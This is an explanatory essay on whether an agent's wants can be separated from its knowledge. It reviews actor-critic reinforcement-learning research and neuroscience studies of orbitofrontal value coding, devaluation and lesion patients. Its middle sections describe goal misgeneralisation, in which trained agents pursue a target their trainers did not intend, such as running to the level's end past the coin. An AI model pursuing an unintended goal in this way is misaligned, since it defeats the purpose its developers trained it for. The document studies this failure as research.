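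They measured *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a representation has no mutual information with future reward, it is useless for predicting that reward. The table shows how each part's representation changed after decoupling in agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

| What the representation gives information about | Actor | Critic |
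|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward will follow | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

The first measure shows how easily an agent could memorise its training levels instead of learning to play in general. The second concerns value estimates, and the third concerns the agent's own actions. The fourth measures how much information the representation holds about which situations follow which, which is part of a world model. The critic became better at representing value and these sequences of situations together, while the actor focused increasingly on information about actions.

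Garcin and colleagues illustrate how the actor's and critic's needs differ with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs only information about whether the current part is good or defective. The critic needs the number of parts left, since this affects how much reward the agent can still earn. So a representation that kept only what the critic needs would not show whether to accept the current part. The researchers argue that one shared representation generally can't be ideal for both jobs, and in their tests an agent with separate representations outperformed one with a shared representation and four times as many weights.

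The actor's information about future reward also rose, by 37 per cent, although its training did not require it to predict reward. The researchers attributed this mainly to the critic's influence on which situations the agent visited. Those situations contained more information about future reward, but the actor picked up about the same share of it as before.

Decoupling the actor and critic does not make an agent's goals independent of its skill. The critic's estimates depend on the trainer's reward, how the world works and what the actor is likely to do next. An engineer could not give the agent a new goal by editing the critic alone, because the trained actor would keep choosing the same actions until further training changed it.

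### Skilled agents with the wrong target

An agent can learn a skill without learning the goal its trainer intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, as opposed to a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

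A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why the number of coins collected can mislead. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a program that chose between three rightward moves, regardless of where the coin was, got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

A small change to the training levels can change what an agent learns to pursue. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins throughout the level. The reward was the same in all these cases, so it alone did not determine what the agent learned to pursue.

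The CoinRun result is good evidence that an agent can play competently without achieving the intended goal. It is weaker evidence that an agent's wants can be separated from its beliefs, because an agent that wanted the coin but believed that coins are always on the far right would also run past it. An agent that did not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place, or that had only a habit of moving right, would do the same.

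Langosco and colleagues tried to address the last possibility by calculating whether a path fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits a fixed rule. In a small grid, they calculated a 99.99 per cent probability that a path towards the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was only 7 per cent for a path from a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it cannot distinguish a mistaken belief from an unintended goal.

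The CoinRun agent's actor and critic had also learned different targets. Across 950 images, the critic's value estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor still walked through the wall in all 114 cases and kept going right, so inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour.

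More recent work looks for training methods that make such errors less likely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that an agent can come close to the highest possible average reward while pursuing the wrong goal. For instance, if levels with a displaced coin are rare, ignoring the coin in them hardly lowers the average. Training can instead minimise *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward, on the levels where that gap is largest. Levels with a displaced coin then have a large effect on training even if they are rare. In grid-world tests, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret.

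### Moving the target inside a network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined and altered the internals of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, predicted which it would do with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese.

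About halfway through the network, the researchers found 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like a map of the maze. In 11 of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To check whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their numbers with ones recorded in another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

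The researchers could also redirect the network by manually raising one number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The network then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored this by the network's average probability of making each correct move towards the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too. The edits also became less effective as the chosen square got further from the route to the top-right corner.

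On the dissociation test, this shows that someone can change where a network heads and leave much of its skill at navigating mazes intact, but not that they have changed the network's goal. The channels record where the cheese is, so the edit resembles giving the network wrong information about the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues also subtracted the pattern of activity that the cheese produced, which made the network less likely to go to the cheese. But they found that this often had the same effect as preventing the network from detecting the cheese at all.

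### Choices between visible targets

A better test of an agent's goals is to show it two objects it can reach and see which one it picks. Langosco and colleagues did this with an agent that had learned to find a yellow line. It chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had learned to pursue colour more than shape.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Twelve had one target, and 96 learned one target and then another. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and ran 100 mazes for each pair.

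The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between objects in this way. The researchers used some of each agent's choices to give every object a single score for that agent. In 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result, so which feature guides an agent's choices seems to depend on the details of the set-up.

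Agents kept some of their earlier preferences when they were trained on a new target. An agent that first learned to find red crosses and then black rings would still tend to favour red things and crosses. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it learned to value the new target's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training on such a pair could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

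Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from the training history alone. Their method represents an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers. Its success suggests that the agents' preferences have a fairly simple structure, even though training stores them in the same networks as the agents' maze-solving skill. But the numbers describe the agents' choices, so they don't show which weights an engineer would have to edit to change a preference without affecting the skill.

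## Whether valuation and world-modelling share brain circuits

Neuroscientists investigate whether the brain keeps its values apart from its world model by recording neurons while an animal makes choices and working out what the activity correlates with.

Four parts of the brain matter most to this question. The *orbitofrontal cortex* is on the underside of the front of the brain, behind the eyes, and receives information from all five senses. The *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* is next to it, nearer the midline, and some papers use the two names for the same area. The *hippocampus*, deeper inside the brain, is best known for cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. *Dopamine neurons* in the midbrain send signals to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. These signals may work like the one that trains an actor, which indicates whether an outcome was better or worse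 than expected.

If the brain were a factored agent, we might expect to find its map in the hippocampus and its scores in the orbitofrontal cortex. Most researchers who look for the scores look for *economic value*, an item's worth to the animal on a single scale for all goods. Economic value is closer than a value estimate to what an animal wants, but it can also depend on the animal's beliefs. For example, a 50 per cent chance of four drops of juice may be worth the same to a monkey as two certain drops. A cell that tracks the gamble's worth is tracking the monkey's liking for juice multiplied by a probability, much as a Q-learning agent's stored estimates combine reward with probability.

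### Cells that track the worth of a juice

*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes the main evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex computes economic value, which comes from an experiment by Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad. Monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts, and the researchers used the choices to work out an exchange rate. If a monkey takes one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple.

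The researchers recorded single neurons in the central part of the region and found three main types. The table shows what each type would track if this monkey chose two drops of grape juice over four of apple juice, with worth measured in drops of apple juice.

| Type of cell | What its activity follows | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Offer value | The worth of one particular juice on offer | 4 for an apple cell, 6 for a grape cell |
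| Chosen value | The worth of whichever juice the monkey picks | 6 |
| Chosen juice | Which juice the monkey picks | Grape |

These descriptions fitted the activity better than many alternatives, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them. The responses were the same whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, and whichever way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it. Later studies found orbitofrontal neurons whose activity also reflected delay, effort or probability. In one study, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the neurons' activity varied with the combined value of the juice and the picture.

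*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) reviews recordings that give more direct evidence about wants. Some orbitofrontal neurons respond to a smell that signals a certain juice, and they respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The smell still signals the same juice, so the response probably drops because the animal wants the juice less.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that the region's main function is to compute the identity and value of goods. Even on this theory, the region represents more than value, because the chosen-juice cells encode which juice the monkey picked, regardless of how much it was worth.

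### A map of the current task

Wilson, Niv and colleagues proposed a second theory in 2014, in which the orbitofrontal cortex represents the *task state*, meaning where an animal is in a task, including facts it cannot see. Suppose that picture A brings juice and picture B does not, until the experimenter swaps the outcomes without warning. An animal that represents the two arrangements as different states can switch back quickly when the old arrangement returns, while one that treats them as the same state has to relearn which picture brings juice after every swap.

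Barack describes how Schuck and colleagues tested this in people. Each participant saw a face and a house superimposed, and had to judge whether the relevant one was young or old. When the age changed, they had to switch from faces to houses or back. Nothing on the screen showed which category applied, so participants had to remember it. The researchers looked in brain scans, which measure blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, for three kinds of hidden information: the current category, the previous category and the previous response. Only the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex carried all three. Wilson and colleagues had tentatively expected to find them in the lateral part.

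Recordings in monkeys also show that some orbitofrontal neurons respond differently depending on the current rule, such as whether to repeat the last choice or switch. The value theory does not easily explain this, because a rule describes how the task works and need not make any option worth more. The task-state theory also has problems. The hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal region, also seem to represent task states, and in one experiment monkeys with large orbitofrontal lesions could still follow a hidden strategy.

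Supporters of the second theory generally accept that worth is one part of a task state, which would make the two theories compatible. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals do not need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between options whose rewards they have experienced directly. They suggest that the region represents the structure of a task in order to predict outcomes, including value. Rao, Six and colleagues (2025), in *Orbitofrontal-sensory cortical interactions in learning and adaptive decision-making*, attribute both functions to the human orbitofrontal cortex, but say that the field still needs a theory that reconciles them. If the region does have both functions, the brain fails the storage test at the level of whole regions.

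### What happens when researchers change the activity

Recordings cannot show whether an animal uses a signal to choose. To test this, researchers have stimulated or silenced the orbitofrontal cortex.

One series of experiments relied on value cells adjusting to the range of offers. Suppose a cell fires ten more spikes a second for the largest offer than for the smallest. One extra spike a second then corresponds to half a drop of juice if offers run from zero to five drops, and to a whole drop if they run from zero to ten. An electric current that adds the same number of spikes to the cells for both juices should therefore make the monkey favour the juice with the larger range. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, report that their earlier experiments produced this bias with currents of 25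 microamps or more. If the cells encoded only which juice was which, there would be no obvious reason for the bias to depend on the range.

In their 2022 experiment, they used currents of only 5 to 15 microamps and showed the two offers one after the other. They stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. The exchange rate between the juices stayed about the same in both cases, but the monkeys' choices became less consistent only when the stimulation came during the second offer. A monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen the second, so the researchers concluded that the region helps to compare values as well as to compute them. The current did not affect response times or error rates, so a general loss of motivation is an unlikely explanation.

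*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) points to a different role, using a task that separates the value estimates a rat uses to choose from those it uses to learn. The rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One opens the left outcome port 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent, and the other does the reverse. The rat must then go to whichever outcome port has opened, where it may get water. At any time, one outcome port gives water on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these odds swap without warning.

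The rat learns about the outcome ports from experience, but it has to work out the worth of each choice port from what it knows about the task. Suppose it expects water on 80 per cent of visits to the left outcome port and 20 per cent of visits to the right one. Its estimates for the choice ports are then

usually opens left: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

usually opens right: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

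If the orbitofrontal cortex drives choice, its activity should follow the difference between these two numbers. If it supports learning, its activity should follow the estimate for the outcome port the rat is visiting, which the rat can compare with the water it gets.

Miller and colleagues made 477 recordings of single neurons or small groups in six rats. The activity was clearly related to the value estimates for the outcome ports but only weakly to those for the choice ports. They also briefly silenced the region in other rats and compared the effects with simulations. These rats behaved like a simulated rat whose value estimates sometimes failed to reach its learning process, and disrupting the simulated rat's use of value in choosing did not produce the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the region sends predictions of reward to a learning process elsewhere in the brain. These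 predictions are value estimates, since the rats presumably wanted water throughout and only their expectations of finding it changed.

Other rodent experiments have produced conflicting results about the orbitofrontal cortex's role in choice. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that silencing the lateral orbital area severely disrupted choices between juices. According to Ballesta and colleagues, the mice used simple strategies instead, such as repeating their last choice or always licking on one side. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that silencing the medial part did not disrupt choice. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict, since the mice compared amounts of juice and Miller's rats had to keep track of changing odds. It is unclear how far the rodent results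 apply to monkeys and people, because rodents have no clear counterpart to much of the primate orbitofrontal cortex.

### The case against economic value in the brain

Experiments like these mostly assume that the brain assigns each option a value and then compares the values. Hayden and Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) that the brain may not do this by default, although they accept that it can when necessary. For example, a thirsty person offered an orange or a car can choose the orange without working out what either is worth.

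Simple rules can also handle harder choices. Suppose a woman's rule for choosing between two flats is to take the cheaper one if the rents differ by more than £100, and otherwise to take the larger one.

| Flat | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | £800 | 40 m² |
| B | £880 | 50 m² |
| C | £960 | 60 m² |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the rents are close and the flat she prefers is larger. But she prefers A to C, because A is £160 cheaper. Giving each flat a single value can't explain all three choices, since each flat would have to be worth more than itself. Hayden and Niv cite evidence that people sometimes have circular preferences like these and tend to compare options one feature at a time.

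They suggest that animals often learn a policy directly instead. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A reinforcement-learning agent's actor might end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The agent would behave as well as possible, but nobody could tell from these strengths that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first. An animal that learned this way would resemble the doorway agent that stores only *go left*.

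One experiment they cite fits this idea well. People learned which of two options was more likely to earn a reward, and which of another two was less likely to bring a punishment. When later asked to choose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to pick the latter. Someone who had learned what the options were worth would pick the former, because it sometimes earns a reward and never brings a punishment. The choice people made makes sense if they had learned only which option to favour in each pair.

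Hayden and Niv also question the neural evidence. In an early study of value-related activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, neurons responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was a better reward, A, but strongly when the alternative was a worse one, C. Hayden and Niv argue that such a signal looks more like the result of a comparison than a value the brain uses to make one.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had already explained this result by range adaptation, the adjustment that the stimulation experiments relied on. On their account, neurons respond weakly to B alongside A because B is near the bottom of the range, and strongly to B alongside C because it is near the top. In their group's recordings, where the juices varied from trial to trial, a neuron's response to apple juice did not depend on the other juice on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017)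 adds that changing the range does not change monkeys' preferences, so the rest of the circuit must correct for the adaptation. Hayden and Niv consider range adaptation but think a code for relative preference is a simpler explanation. Ballesta and colleagues answer that no causal evidence supports the proposal that monkeys choose without comparing values, whereas stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex changes choices in ways their own theory predicts.

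Some psychologists also doubt that people have a single scale of worth. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) imagine a university that must choose between a stronger researcher and a stronger teacher. They argue that neither is better overall, since one is better for research and the other for teaching, and that most everyday choices also depend on the goal at the time. If they are right, a person has several wants and no fixed way to weigh them against each other. That would rule out a single table of scores, but the wants could still be separate from the person's knowledge of how to satisfy them.

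### Neurons that only look like value cells

A neuron's activity can rise with value even if the neuron represents something else. Suppose an experiment uses three juices, and a neuron responds to each with a strength unrelated to the juice's value. The three responses have six possible orders, of which one matches the animal's ranking from worst to best and another matches it in reverse, so about a third of such neurons would appear to rise or fall steadily with value. Hayden and Niv raise this possibility because some orbitofrontal neurons become more active as value increases, others become less active, and most show no relationship with value.

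Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, based on the idea that values add up. If one picture signals 0.1 millilitres of juice, then two such pictures shown together should produce about the same neural activity as a single picture that signals 0.2 millilitres, even if the animal has never seen the pair before. There would be no reason to expect this if the neurons encoded the identity of the pictures or rewards instead. Hayden and Niv did not know of any experiment that had tried this test.

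Value is also correlated with attention, arousal, vigour of movement and choice, so a neuron related to one of these can appear to encode value. Miller and colleagues recorded a neuron in rats whose firing varied with the difference in value between two choice ports. But its firing also varied with which port the rat picked, and rats usually pick the better one. Once the researchers had accounted for the rat's choice, value explained none of the remaining variation.

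Experimenters infer an item's worth from the animal's preferences, which creates another problem that statistical corrections cannot solve. People can come to prefer an item simply because an experimenter drew their attention to it, and activity in brain areas associated with value changes along with the preference. The item's worth may have changed, or it may have stayed the same while the neurons followed preference. Researchers would need a measure of worth that does not depend on choices to tell which, and Hayden and Niv doubt that such a measure is possible even in theory.

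### Value signals across the brain

Signals related to value also appear outside the orbitofrontal cortex. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists the medial prefrontal cortex, part of the striatum and part of the thalamus as other areas with such signals, and notes that disrupting any of them affects decisions. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, report such signals even in the visual cortex.

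Stott and Redish consider three explanations. The brain might hold several copies of one signal, which they think is unlikely because the signals differ in subtle ways. Value might instead adjust the strength of signals that have another function. For instance, a visual neuron that detects a particular shape may fire more when that shape predicts juice, but its function is still to detect the shape. Or the brain might have several decision systems, each with its own method of valuing options.

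The timing of the signals supports the idea that different regions have different functions. In both monkeys and rats, value-related activity appeared in the lower part of the striatum before it appeared in the ventromedial prefrontal or orbitofrontal cortex. In the monkeys, activity in the striatum also predicted the decision before the choice period, while activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did not. This is some evidence against the view that the brain makes such decisions in the orbitofrontal area, although the region that shows a signal first need not be the one that determines the choice.

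Counting responsive neurons does not reveal what a brain region does. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* (2021) compared the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex in the same monkeys and the same task, and reported very similar proportions of task-related neurons in both. But the orbitofrontal neurons encoded the worth of each offer and not the monkey's eye movements, while the anterior cingulate neurons encoded the eye movements and not the worth of the offers.

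### Separate codes in the same neurons

Two kinds of information can share the same neurons and still be separate. Suppose a monkey is offered juice, and two of its neurons each fire one extra spike for every drop on offer. If the monkey accepts, the first neuron fires four more spikes and the second fires four fewer. For an offer of two drops, the neurons' spike counts change by 2 and 2 if the monkey refuses, and by 6 and −2 if it accepts. The sum of the changes is 4 either way, because it depends only on the size of the offer. The difference is 0 if the monkey refuses and 8 if it accepts, whatever the size of the offer.

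On a graph of the two neurons' activity, with one axis for each neuron, offer size and choice lie along perpendicular directions. Each neuron mixes the two variables, but a third neuron could recover either one by weighting its inputs suitably. The agent that stored only the sum and difference of its map and its want worked the same way.

Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that value and choice were represented separably in that brain region in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw an offer of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 drops of juice. It accepted by keeping its eyes on a point for several seconds and refused by looking away. The researchers made 410 recordings of single neurons or small groups, and found no sign that individual neurons specialised in one variable.

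They then looked for the directions in the whole population's activity that best matched the size of the offer, the monkey's choice and the reward it could expect from that choice. These directions were at most modestly correlated. Activity along the offer direction distinguished large offers from small ones soon after the offer appeared, whether or not the monkey accepted it. This signal had faded about a second and a half later.

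A region can therefore contribute to both valuation and world-modelling without using one code for both. Kimmel and colleagues did not test whether other parts of the brain read these directions separately. They also separated value from choice, which is different from separating wants from knowledge.

The way the brain encodes value can depend on the task. In *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, Elston and Wallis (2025) trained two monkeys to choose between pictures whose reward amounts depended on whether a cue earlier in the trial indicated state A or state B. Neurons in the hippocampus tended to represent the state when the cue appeared, and neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex did so later, when the monkey had to choose. Between the cue and the choice, slow rhythms in the two regions became more synchronised, with signs that the hippocampus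 was leading. Elston and Wallis suggest that the hippocampus signals to the orbitofrontal cortex which set of values to use.

Both regions also encoded value, and the hippocampal code was more similar across states. In each region, the values of the pictures lay roughly along a line in the population's activity. Between states A and B, this line turned by an average of 34 degrees in the hippocampus and 77 degrees in the orbitofrontal cortex. In state B, another neuron with fixed input weights suited to state A would pick up about 83 per cent of the hippocampal signal (the cosine of 34 degrees) but only 22 per cent of the orbitofrontal one. This calculation is idealised, and computer programs trained to read value from either region's recordings in one state did much worse in the other.

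The hippocampus, the more obvious place for a map, had a more general code for value than the orbitofrontal cortex, whose code depended heavily on the state of the task. But the monkeys had no reason to want the reward more in one state than the other. The cue changed how much reward each picture would bring, so a picture's value in this experiment reflects what the monkeys had learned about the pictures as well as how much they wanted the reward.

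## Whether wants can change while knowledge stays the same in animals and people

Researchers can change how much an animal wants a food without changing what it knows about getting it. If the animal's behaviour then adjusts without further learning, its wants can change while its knowledge stays the same.

### Making a food unwanted

In the devaluation test, which psychologists also use to tell goal-directed actions from habits, an animal first learns that one cue brings, say, peanuts and another brings sweets. The experimenter then lets it eat peanuts until it wants no more, and gives it a choice between the two cues. In the strictest version, the animal gets no food during these choices, because otherwise it could learn from getting peanuts that their cue had become a bad one. An animal that switches to the sweets cue straight away must be combining its old knowledge of which cue brings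 peanuts with its new lack of interest in them.

Healthy monkeys switch, but Murray and Fellows (2021) report in *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* that monkeys switch much less after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex or to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps animals respond to food and danger. Damage to the hippocampus, the region best known for spatial maps, makes no difference, so the hippocampus is not needed for this kind of knowledge.

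Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015), in *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, used a drug to temporarily silence parts of the orbitofrontal cortex in five monkeys. When they silenced the posterior part before a meal, the monkeys kept choosing pictures that led to the food they had just eaten. Silencing it after the meal had no effect. Silencing the anterior part affected choices only when it was done after the meal. The researchers concluded that the posterior part updates a food's worth and the anterior part applies the update to choices. This conclusion does not easily explain why silencing the anterior part before the meal had no effect, since the drug was still active when the monkeys chose.

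The monkeys' wants had changed even when their choices of pictures had not. When both foods were in front of them, they still refused the one they were full of. With the anterior part silenced, they could still pick the rewarded picture from familiar pairs. This doesn't fully rule out a loss of knowledge, because the task requires knowing only that a picture brings food, not which food.

Liu, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct contributions of anterior and posterior orbitofrontal cortex to outcome-guided behavior*, tested learning separately in 48 people. On the first day, participants learned which patterns brought a food smell and which brought clean air. Some patterns brought a sweet smell and others a savoury one, but any food smell counted as correct, so participants didn't have to remember which pattern brought which smell. On the second day, they ate a meal matching one of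 the smells until they felt very full. They then chose between sweet and savoury patterns without receiving any smells.

The researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the network around either the anterior or the posterior part of the orbitofrontal cortex. Disrupting the posterior network before the meal made participants more likely to choose patterns that led to the smell of the food they had eaten. Disrupting the anterior network then had no effect, but disrupting it before the first day's learning impaired choices a day later, long after the effects of the pulses should have worn off. This second result is weaker because it faded as participants repeated the experiment, and the anterior and posterior groups did not differ significantly.

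In every condition, the smell of the eaten food became less pleasant. Disrupting these networks therefore did not prevent the change in liking, but it impaired either learning what each pattern led to or acting on the new preference.

Reber, Feinstein and colleagues (2017), in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, found a similar split in people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) describes the experiment. Six patients pressed two keys to get sweet or savoury food from vending machines, then ate as much as they could of one of the foods. Like healthy participants, they said they now wanted that food less. But they pressed its key as often as before, although they knew they would have to eat whatever they collected.

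Manohar and Akam point out that the machines still delivered food during the final stage, so healthy participants could have learned then to press one key less. The patients may therefore have had trouble changing any established behaviour, whether or not a want was involved. The evidence that the patients' wants had changed is also weaker than for the monkeys, because it consists of ratings, whereas the monkeys refused the food itself.

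### A want the rats had never had

Devaluation takes a want away, but Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, gave rats a want they had never had. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube put a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

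After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that make the body short of sodium. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt, so these animals had never been in that state. The next day, the levers appeared without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time they saw it in this new state, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. After the rats had free access to salt for several days, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the very salty solution again.

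This is strong evidence that the brain can apply a new want to existing knowledge. The rats could not have learned that the lever was good, because everything they had experienced with it was unpleasant. They also could not have learned that salt is good when sodium is low, because their sodium had never been low. They had learned that this lever meant a salty taste, and the state of their bodies determined how much they wanted that taste.

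A Q-learning agent would fail this test, because its value estimate for the lever would stay low until new experience corrected it. Robinson and Berridge instead use a model that combines the learned value of a cue, *r*, with a number *κ* that reflects the state of the body. Leaving out later events, the pull of the cue is

*r* + log *κ*

Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. In the rat's usual state *κ* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pull is −2. If the sodium shortage raises *κ* to about 55, the logarithm is 4 and the pull becomes +2. This increase has to apply specifically to salt, since the rats became no keener on the sugar lever. That requires a record that the lever predicts saltiness, not just something bad.

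The brain's reward signals can change in the same way. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in rats were less active than normal when the animals tasted salt, but responded more strongly to salt than to sugar once the animals were short of sodium.

A new want does not always affect everything a rat has learned. Robinson and Berridge note that in other experiments, rats short of sodium did not perform actions that had earlier produced salt until they had tasted salt again while short of sodium. The body's needs may immediately change how attractive a cue is, while decisions that rely on remembering how good an outcome was change only after the animal experiences that outcome in its new state.

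Another possible interpretation is that the rats' values didn't change. Perhaps a rat always wants enough sodium, and the injection only made salt useful for getting it. But the rats had no experience from which to learn that salt relieves the shortage, so the rule connecting the two was probably innate. Under either interpretation, salt's worth to the rat depends on something other than what the rat has learned about the lever.

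### High test scores and bad choices

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had been responsible at work and at home until, at 35, surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. According to *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017), he performed normally or better on almost all standard tests of intelligence, language and attention. Yet he lost his job because he was unreliable, his marriage ended, and he eventually moved in with his parents.

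Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, quote the original report's account of his decisions. He invested all his savings in a business with a man his family had warned him about, and went bankrupt. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He compared seating plans, menus, atmosphere and management, and drove to each restaurant to see how busy it was, but still could not decide.

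EVR's trouble with restaurants looks more like difficulty using his values than a change in them, since he was weighing the things most diners care about. His investment is harder to interpret. He may have cared less about losing money, misjudged his partner, or failed to act on a correct judgement, and one patient's history isn't enough to tell which.

His test scores also do not show that his capability was intact, because problems in standard tests are clearly defined, while those in everyday life often are not. Schneider and Koenigs describe less structured tasks in which patients with similar damage did worse, such as planning how to save money or searching for a flat. In the flat search, the patients took longer than healthy people and found fewer workable options. So evidence that damage can impair choice while sparing intelligence does not show that it can change values while sparing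 capability.

In 2007, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah asked patients for simple preferences, for example between foods or colours. Patients with ventromedial damage more often made circular choices, like the woman comparing flats. Their preferences may have been reliably circular, or so weak and changeable that their answers varied from moment to moment.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested these explanations by giving 13 patients the same choices between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles 15 times each. They assumed that a person may use a different ranking each time, but always uses some ranking. The chances of choosing one item over another must then satisfy

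*P*(A over B) + *P*(B over C) − *P*(A over C) ≤ 1

for any three items. Suppose a patient picks A over B, B over C and A over C 60 per cent of the time each. The sum is 0.6, so she passes, although she will choose in a circle about a quarter of the time if each choice is independent. If she picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 10 per cent, the sum is 1.7 and she fails.

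None of the patients significantly violated the condition in any of the three categories. In a separate set of choices, each made once, about 10 per cent of the patients' choices were cyclical, compared with about 6 per cent for healthy people. Yu and colleagues concluded that the damage makes preferences less stable but does not abolish them. They could not tell whether the damage disturbs the valuations themselves or the ability to recall and repeat earlier preferences. In patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, about 9 per cent of choices were cyclical, so the effect may not be specific to the ventromedial area.

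Other evidence suggests that much of what these patients want survives. Messimeris and colleagues report that patients still found it pleasant to win money, and that studies disagree about whether the damage makes people more impatient or more willing to take risks. The damage can even improve some decisions. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) found in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* that people with medial prefrontal damage bet with less bias than healthy people.

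### Gambling and shopping on dopamine drugs

Some people with Parkinson's disease start to gamble, shop or eat compulsively after they begin treatment. The disease destroys dopamine neurons, and doctors treat it with L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which mimic dopamine. A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, found that about 45 per cent of patients had at least one impulse control behaviour. Binge eating affected 23.2 per cent, compulsive shopping 15.1 per cent and pathological gambling 4.2 per cent.

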